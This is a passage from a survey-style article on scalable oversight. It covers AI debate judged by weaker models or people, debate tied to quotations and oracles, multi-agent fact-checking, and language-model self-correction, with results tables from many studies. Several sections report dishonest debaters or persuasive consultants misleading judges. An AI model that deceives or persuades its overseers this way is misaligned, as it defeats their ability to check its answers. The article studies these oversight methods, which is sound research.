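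| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the judge accepted far fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Gemini 3 Flash could solve just 12.5% of the puzzles itself, yet with a critic it accepted only about a fifth of the wrong solutions. These puzzles are easier to check than to solve because the judge can test a proposed rule against the example grids.

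These pairings met two conditions that the other two did not. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On the two pairings that did not improve, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. All five proposers were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough. Second, the judge must treat the critique as a claim to verify. When gpt-oss-20B had a critic to read, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said and did much less checking of its own.

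One programming problem was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated the task as impossible only when s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases, produced a table of check marks and accepted the program. The critic objected that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge checked this itself with three nodes, where a root with two leaves gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program would wrongly attempt s = 3. It then rejected the program.

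In another case, a gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program failed when n = 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table listing a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Running the program once with n = 0 would have shown the error.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening, its scores on the three improved pairings were statistically indistinguishable from those after a full debate, and 94% to 99% of its verdicts were the same. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. These results are awkward for the theory, which attributes debate's power to many rounds of reply. However, the models in both sets of experiments had no training in debate and may not have known how to use the extra rounds.

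The gain from debate depends on the judge's prompt and size. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the large Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and a judge as large as the critic, it was 3.3 points. In both cases the gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while the debate score barely changed. In the pairings that improved, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so a critic seems to raise a weak judge only to about the critic's level.

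That closeness may also mean that judges were partly just following the critic. The checking rates suggest otherwise, but they come from a single model, Claude Opus, which labeled the transcripts, and no human checked its labels. The critics had no incentive to mislead, so these experiments don't show how judges would respond to critics that had one.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate starts to help once the judge passes some threshold of capability. This is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. The three pairings that improved were also the most capable, and both conditions failed on the other two, so nobody can yet tell whether capability or one of the conditions matters most. The experiments could also have missed a gain of up to about three to five points on the two pairings that seemed unchanged.

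### Why people and weaker models may differ

Questions of fact are a harder test of debate than code and puzzles, where the judge can work out whether an objection is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. Human judges chose the statement they thought was true, read the debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

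Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a consultant argued for one statement, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%), but the judges became more confident. In a separate analysis that combined several people's answers after a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so the evidence is thinner than that total suggests. The debate percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, a difference that could easily arise by chance with groups of this size. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but its final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a judge who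 is wrong more than 40% of the time is a poor overseer.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, not quite a significant drop, and it was still right much more often than the human judges. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and three other large commercial models showed no significant change. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong.

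Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the large models' training data, and a judge who already knows the answer can lose more accuracy from a confusing debate than it can gain from a clear one. If a debate made judges switch answers at random one time in five, a judge who started at 85% would fall to 71%, while one who started at 41% would rise to about 45%. Such switching could explain Claude Sonnet 4's decline, but only a small part of the human gain.

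Prior knowledge doesn't explain all the results, because Gemma-3-4B had plenty of room to improve and ended up no better than guessing. It may be too weak to follow the arguments, like Gemma 7B in the 2024 tests and Qwen3-4B on code. Carro and colleagues think debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge, but people did benefit, even though they are presumably much weaker than the debaters on these topics. Kenton and colleagues suggested another possible explanation in 2024, that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers tune them to answer questions directly.

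The researchers also told some models to start from a false belief, to make them more like the people who held one. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its false belief may be following the prompt. A model that knows a fact but is told to deny it differs from a person who has never heard of it.

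It is also unclear how the people in this experiment recognized the truth, since they could not confirm most of what they read. The true account may have fitted better with other things they knew. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have argued less well for falsehoods because its developers trained it to be honest. If so, the honest side's advantage might shrink with debaters trained to win.

### What argument alone can add

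Debate works best in cases like the programming example, where the judge had the problem and the program in front of it and, once the critic had named the right case, could confirm the flaw by adding three numbers. One of the factual debates was about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Each debater can give a detailed and consistent account, but a judge who doesn't know about the accident can only decide which account sounds more likely. If it picks the right one, it has guessed correctly which debater to believe without confirming the fact.

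A judge can sometimes learn from what the debaters don't dispute. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob doesn't reveal it to prove her wrong, the judge can infer that she is telling the truth. This works because Bob could have shown the pixel. If neither of them can show it, Bob can deny that it is green, and the judge can't tell who is lying.

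## What changes when a debate is tied to outside evidence?

If two debaters disagree about a fact the judge doesn't know, letting them show the judge a piece of the evidence may help. Researchers have tested this mostly with reading comprehension. The debaters have read a long passage that the judge has not, and the judge has to choose between two answers to a question about it.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew the passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, but these arguments did not help the judges. The same group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and the judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

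Live debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where 19 people served as both debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.04). The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project.

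In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated the answers to questions about a passage. Model judges were 76% accurate with debate and 48% accurate when they saw only the question and the two answers. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program checked each quotation against the text and showed the judge whether it matched. The judge could then be confident that the quoted words were in the passage without reading it or trusting the debater.

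A quotation that matches the passage can still mislead. If the passage says "Everyone believed the ship was lost", a debater can quote "the ship was lost" as proof that it sank, and the program will approve the quotation. The program catches only invented quotations, so the judge must rely on the opponent, who has also read the passage, to expose a selective one by quoting the whole sentence.

Critics doubt that these gains come from better judging. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge working alone sees less information than a judge reading a debate. A few relevant sentences from the passage would probably help a judge even if nobody argued about them. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't remove this difference in information, because in consultancy nobody supplies the quotations that would expose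 a dishonest consultant.

A fairer test would give one group of judges the debate and another group the same quotations without the arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better still when they could read the article themselves, which also suggests that much of the benefit comes from the text. Finding the right few sentences is useful when a source is too long for the judge to read, but it's a different skill from seeing through a bad argument. The hidden-passage experiments can't measure how much debate helps judges see through bad arguments.

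### Checking only the disputed step

When debaters supply the quotations, they control what the judge sees. In the theory of *doubly-efficient debate*, the judge can also question an outside source, called an oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mainly uses the oracle to represent human judgment, but its definition also covers search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other programs.

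In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning and Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, even if the argument has 10,000, and the result decides the debate. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and wins even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, both debaters had unlimited computing power.

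This requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters must also predict the oracle's answer about each step, since Bob has to know which step to point to. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras concede that this may overestimate what the models can do. They also leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

A debate can also use an oracle whose answers vary, as when reviewers disagree about whether a study is flawed. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

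Her predictions have to be accurate because small errors can add up over a long argument. Suppose that changing the probability of every oracle answer by a small amount can change the probability of the final conclusion by up to K times that amount. The number of ratings needed then grows with K². The published protocol uses 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples to check the disputed step, which is about 20 million even when K is 1. These constants suit a proof rather than a working system, and a looser guarantee would need far fewer samples. But a "constant" number of queries can still be very large, because "constant" only means that the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

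*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read from the problem and the debate transcript. Suppose the debate is about the output of a logic circuit with a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, because 2^20 is just over a million. It then reads three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the total is log₂(s) + 3.

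They prove that the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. They conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because any question whose answer depends on every bit needs at least 20. If checking the debate takes a circuit with a trillion gates, their method uses 43 queries. That is still very few, but the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the check is closed-book because the judge consults nothing beyond the problem and the transcript.

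### When the critic has to look things up too

In both of these protocols, Bob already knows which step is wrong. If the steps are claims about the world, he may have to look them up as well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a way to choose a step without knowing which one is false.

Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it, and claims that two-thirds of them do. As in the earlier drug example, if most papers don't support it, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supportive, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report by checking one of them at random. If she instead claims that only 50 of 99 papers support it, a single false report could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets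 Bob object that the argument is too fragile, in which case Alice loses.

The protocol uses the same measure of fragility, ρ, as the prover-estimator protocol, but it is simpler, and its guarantee holds for each question instead of only on average.

When checking a paper requires a further debate of the same kind, Bob's overall chance of catching a false claim is the product of his chances at each level. With three levels, it is at least 1 in 64 per attempt. About 190 attempts give him a 95% chance, while checking everything would take nearly a million queries if each claim rested on 99 others. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query the human or outside source and see the answers. With ρ = 4 at all three levels, any checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 52 queries.

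This limit is consistent with the constant number of queries in doubly-efficient debate because the two results count different queries. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count only the judge's queries because they assume that Bob can predict the answers, while Li and colleagues also count Bob's. So one lookup may be enough when the critic already knows the facts, but otherwise the critic and judge together have to make many more.

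### When a few lookups made the judge worse

One small experiment suggests that a few lookups can do more harm than good. In results posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, then used them to generate 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Because the continents were invented, no model could know the answers from training.

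Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of that model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not see the description, but it could ask an oracle whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

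| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The figures for zero to five queries each come from 318 debates, three for each question. With the larger judge, the dishonest side won about 6 debates with no queries, 28 with one and 30 with two. With the smaller judge, the rise from 59 dishonest wins to 68 with one query could be chance, but the rise to 83 with two is less likely to be. The perfect score with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates. A judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time, as the larger judge was with no queries, would get 39 in a row right nearly half the time, so this doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none.

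The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two main causes. About 60% of the larger judge's errors began when the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and the oracle answered that it was false. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable.

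About 80% of the smaller judge's errors began when it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to a rival. The dishonest debater argued that the rival had kept control of the mountain passes. Confirmation from the oracle wouldn't tell the judge which economy gained more, but a judge may take it as a sign that the debater is honest.

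Both problems arise because the experiment departs from the theory's assumptions. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic chooses a step that the conclusion depends on, and the oracle answers correctly. In the experiment, the judge chose what to ask without that guidance, and the oracle's "yes" or "no" often settled nothing. A more accurate oracle would fix many of the larger judge's errors, but it would not stop a judge from asking about the wrong thing.

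The experiment has other limits. The models were small, and old by late 2026. The larger judge was also right 98% of the time without evidence, so lookups could raise its accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot. That score is suspicious because the judge knew nothing about these places. The right answers may simply have sounded better. In the blockade question, for example, the right answer included a 60% fall in the rival's toll revenue, while the wrong one gave no figures.

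### Giving the debaters a calculator

Researchers can also give outside tools to the debaters instead of the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their debaters a calculator and had GPT-4o-mini judge the debates without one. The test used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one.

They also argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. Suppose a judge believes whatever a model tells it. In their tests on a sample of such problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight. Their alternative is the *agent score difference* (ASD), which measures how much a model gains by telling the truth:

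ASD = log p_true − log p_false

p_true is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability it gives to the wrong answer after a model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A judge that believes everything assigns probability 1 in both cases, so its ASD is 0.

The researchers reported a version based on squared errors to avoid infinite values. It simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false) and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge working alone scored 1.24, and a judge that read a single argument with no opponent scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the model, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. This judge seems to have been much easier to mislead when it could talk to a model that was trying to persuade it.

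The judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 81% alone and 85% after a debate, so the advantage of debate is smaller than it may look. These percentages can be worked out from the scores because p_true and p_false add up to 1 when the judge works alone or when both debaters speak at the same time. The method also depends on models arguing for falsehoods about as well as a truly deceptive model would.

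The experiment is a weak test of the calculator's effect, partly because the published averages combine debaters that had one with debaters that didn't. The researchers also asked for wrong answers with conceptual mistakes, such as subtracting the wrong number, because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make arithmetic slips. A calculator can't settle a dispute about which numbers to subtract. Tools such as search or code execution, which the researchers suggest for future work, would make a better test.

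### Discussion as a way to check facts

Much of the research that combines debate with search studies fact-checking systems in which several models of similar strength work together to reach a better answer. The models look at evidence, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the final judge may only count votes or break ties. The results can show whether evidence and discussion improve accuracy, but not whether a weak judge could resist a stronger model that was trying to win the debate.

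In *Tool-MAD*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a system with two agents. One retrieves passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the web. After each round, each agent can rewrite its queries in response to what the other said. If they still disagree after three rounds, or if automatic scores suggest that their answers don't fit the evidence or the question, a third model decides. The researchers varied the agents' tools and tested the system on 200 claims from each of four sets. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

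| Tools of the two agents | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None and none | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Web search and none | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 |
| Wikipedia and none | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Web search and web search | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikipedia | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Wikipedia and web search | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |

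Tools usually helped, and two different tools helped more than two copies of the same one. Jeong and colleagues think agents with the same tool tend to retrieve overlapping material and so share blind spots. The one drop, from 62.0% to 60.5% on FEVER, is a difference of three claims and could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the full system extend about six points either way.

Rewriting the queries during the discussion added between 0 and 2.5 points, much less than access to the tools did. Retrieval alone did not help a single GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 44.0% across the four sets with it and 47.0% without it. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or incomplete documents. The two-agent system built on the same model averaged 71.0%, but it differed from the single model in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the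 discussion.

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of search and discussion by removing each separately. Its system splits a long answer into single claims. Three agents, also based on GPT-4o-mini, then judge each claim over two rounds, during which they can search the web, and decide by majority vote. On two sets of claims, the full system accepted 24% and 25% of the false ones. Those rates rose to 29% and 34% without the second round of discussion, and to 48% and 52% without search.

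Removing search had much less effect on true claims, with the system accepting 83% and 84% of them, compared with 86% and 85% for the full system. In this experiment, outside evidence mainly helped the system catch false claims. This fits the earlier finding that judges without a reference answer tend to be lenient, although the two sets together contained only 98 false claims.

More searching helped only in some cases. Ning and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare agents that chose when to search with agents that had to search before speaking. Compulsory search had the higher F1 score for detecting false claims on two datasets, and optional search had the higher score on the other three. They also tried to reduce searching by requiring it only if the agents disagreed after the first round. This did worse overall, because the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and the discussion stopped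 before anyone could correct it.

Three agents with optional search had no consistent advantage over an earlier system in which a single model searched for evidence. With GPT-4o, the single-model system had a higher F1 score for false claims on two datasets and a lower score on three.

DebateCV, the system in *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the original idea of debate. One model argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a moderator decides. All three read the same fixed evidence. The researchers used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, which professional fact-checkers had already investigated. They tested each claim with the evidence the fact-checkers had collected, with evidence from an automatic search, and with no evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

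| Method | Human-collected evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model (GPT-4o) | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Three models voting (GPT-4o) | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| Two models cooperating (GPT-4o) | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| Debate (GPT-4o as moderator) | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |
| One model, trained for the task (Llama 3.1 8B) | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Debate with a trained moderator (Llama 3.1 8B) | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

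Better evidence improved accuracy more than debate did. With GPT-4o as moderator, accuracy rose by 18.4 points when the fact-checkers' own evidence replaced retrieved evidence. Debate was 5.2 points more accurate than a single model on retrieved evidence and 11.6 points more accurate on the fact-checkers' evidence, but it was at most one point more accurate than two models that cooperated. So most of debate's advantage over a single model may come from having a second model look at the material, whether or not the two take opposite sides.

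The trained moderator scored 65.0% with no evidence, probably because it learned from the training claims which kinds of statement fact-checkers tend to reject. This also suggests a weakness in the benchmark, since a system can score well that way without checking anything.

Having models argue opposing sides did help in some cases. One claim was that a New Zealand law did not require a certain kind of medical care. A single model accepted the claim because the evidence showed that legislators had rejected an amendment to add this requirement. A vote among three models also accepted it, although one of them had noticed that the law already contained the requirement. In the debate, the model arguing against the claim quoted the law and explained that legislators had rejected the amendment because it was redundant. The moderator then correctly rejected the claim.

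## Can a model find its own mistakes without outside feedback?

In self-critique, the model that wrote an answer looks for flaws in it and revises it, whereas in a debate a second model looks for the flaws. *Self-Refine* (2023) uses separate prompts for the answer, the feedback and the revision, and repeats the last two steps until the model meets a stopping condition. Outside information can enter this loop at several points. The feedback may include a search result or an error message. Less obviously, the decision to stop may depend on the correct answer. If a program ends the loop as soon as the model's answer is correct, the model can't go on to replace it with a wrong one. The prompts can also add information. When the feedback prompt explains the task better than the first prompt did, the second answer may improve even if the model found no mistake.

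### The dispute over the early results

In 2023, papers on Self-Refine and similar methods, such as RCI and Reflexion, reported large gains from having a model revise its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that RCI and Reflexion had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision, with and without using the correct answers in this way. The table shows accuracy in percent.

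| Model and task | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | No outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, factual questions (HotpotQA) | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Guessing could explain much of GPT-3.5's gain on the common-sense questions. Each has five options, and 24.2% of the first answers were wrong. Picking at random from the remaining options, twice if necessary, would fix half of these errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

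Every model Huang and colleagues tested got worse at both mathematics and common-sense questions when it reviewed its own answers without access to the correct ones. GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its mathematics answers, but when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often sound relevant, so asking the model to look for problems may push it towards one of them. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

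Huang and colleagues traced Self-Refine's gain on one writing task to a weak first prompt. Self-Refine reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0%. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine's revision step lowered this to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues sorted the literature up to May 2024 by where the feedback came from: the model itself, outside tools and documents, correct answers, or extra training. They also asked whether each experiment started from the best first answer the model could have given. A method that uses a search engine only for corrections fails this test, because the model could have searched before answering. A method that uses a code interpreter for corrections passes, because the model has to write a program before there is anything to run.

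They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can split its answer into parts and check each separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training. They thought the main obstacle was producing good feedback.

### The same loop with and without tools

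*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-matched comparison from this period between checking with and without tools. To check an answer to a factual question, the model wrote search queries, read short extracts from the web pages it found, described any problems and revised its answer. In the version without tools, it followed the same prompts but wrote the "evidence" from memory. For arithmetic, the model wrote a program and an interpreter returned the result or an error message.

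The table gives ChatGPT's results. The first three rows show F1, which here measures how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, and the last three show accuracy in percent.

| Task | First answer | Loop without tools | Loop with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
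| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP (arithmetic with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

On the factual questions, the loop added 7.7 points on average with search and 2.3 without it. On the arithmetic problems, the interpreter added only one or two points to what the model achieved by rereading its program. This is probably because running a program reveals a crash or an absurd result, but a program that adds the wrong numbers still runs normally. When Gou and colleagues used the correct answers so that the model revised only its wrong ones, the arithmetic scores rose by another five or six points, more than the interpreter had added.

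Gou and colleagues also started the loop from answers the model had written with search, which partly addresses the objection about weak first answers. Checking still raised F1 from 64.8 to 72.2 on AmbigNQ and from 69.8 to 81.8 on TriviaQA, but made no real difference on HotpotQA.

A third test, on offensive language, is less convincing. With feedback from a program that scores toxicity, the share of prompts that led ChatGPT to write something toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. Without that feedback, it rose to 22.3%. But the same program graded the final text, so some of the drop may have come from ChatGPT fitting its text to that program's scoring.

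### Which tasks gain today

Newer models are better at correcting themselves. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction without outside feedback on word games and on logic, reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of all questions on which a wrong answer became right, then the percentage on which a right answer became wrong.

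| Model | Logic formulas | Reasoning, short answer | Reasoning, multiple choice | Expert questions, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
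| Gemini Pro (3 or 2.5) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

The logic task gained the most and lost almost nothing. In this task, the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such a set of values can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses and requires no outside information.

On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed many answers for a small net gain. It first answered 22 of 200 correctly. Revision corrected 22 wrong answers but changed 17 of the 22 right ones to wrong, for a final score of 27. Five of the original right answers stayed right, and about three would have if the second answers had been unrelated to the first, so most of the revision looks like guessing again.

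Averaged over the five models, scores rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, 13.4 on questions about who is lying and 12.7 on time arithmetic. They fell by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, 3.4 on sarcasm questions and 2.5 on sports questions. Two other models rated each type of question for how much reasoning it needed and how easy its answers were to check. Both ratings correlated with the gain in score, at 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of checking.

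Some of the gains may come from extra reasoning rather than from finding mistakes. The logic-grid puzzles gained most, even though the raters thought their answers were harder to check than those of most other tasks. On the short-answer questions, the first prompt asked for an exact short answer, while the revision prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts added no information about the task, but the extra reasoning could still have helped. They also did not compare revision with sampling several answers and choosing the most common one.

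Revision can also hurt when a task has no single right answer. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models changed their clues less often and improved at least slightly.

### How many mistakes must revision fix?

On the 400 multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 140 right answers and 260 wrong ones. Revision fixed 51 of the wrong answers but made 53 of the right ones wrong, so the number of right answers fell to 138.

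This gets harder as models improve, because they have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)f − ps,

so revision pays only if f/s is greater than p/(1 − p). Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones. It still nearly broke even, because it started with so many wrong answers.

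To raise its score by revising its answers, a model that starts with 90% right must correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. On 400 questions, if it spoiled just 5% of its 360 right answers, it would lose 18 and need to correct at least 19 of the 40 wrong ones to improve. The required ratio was even higher for GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' mathematics test, because it started with 191 of 200 answers right and had only nine to correct.

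If the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the known correct one, revision can't spoil a correct answer, so s is zero and any fix raises accuracy. The formula leaves out the cost of the extra model calls and gives equal weight to fixing an answer and spoiling one. If spoiling an answer does twice as much harm as fixing one does good, revision helps only when it fixes more than two answers for each one it spoils.

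### Errors a model could correct but doesn't

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't recognize it or because it never looks for it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer, then lets the model continue. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is in its own answer to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%.

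The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often have corrected the error but didn't. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

Models catch planted errors more easily than their own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The mistakes they missed may come from gaps in knowledge or ability, which a reminder to look again can't fill.

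Developers can also train a model to withhold answers it can't confirm. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) built training examples as follows:

1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that tests the same fact.
3. The original model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
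5. A judge model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the example ends with the model declining to answer.

The researchers kept only examples where agreement went with a right first answer and disagreement with a wrong one. The trained model then goes through these steps by itself. The training skips the false answers in the examples, so the model never learns to produce them. The table shows results on TriviaQA for one version of the method, as percentages of all questions.

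| Model | Right answers before and after | Wrong answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.3 | 22.0 → 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 60.9 | 32.2 → 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 75.0 | 14.8 → 10.1 |

Gemma avoided four to five wrong answers for each right answer it lost, while Llama avoided only about one. The method reduces errors mainly by getting the model to decline to answer, so its value depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The trained model consults nothing outside itself, but reference answers and stronger models helped create its training examples. It can still give a false answer that it repeats consistently.

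### When good feedback doesn't help

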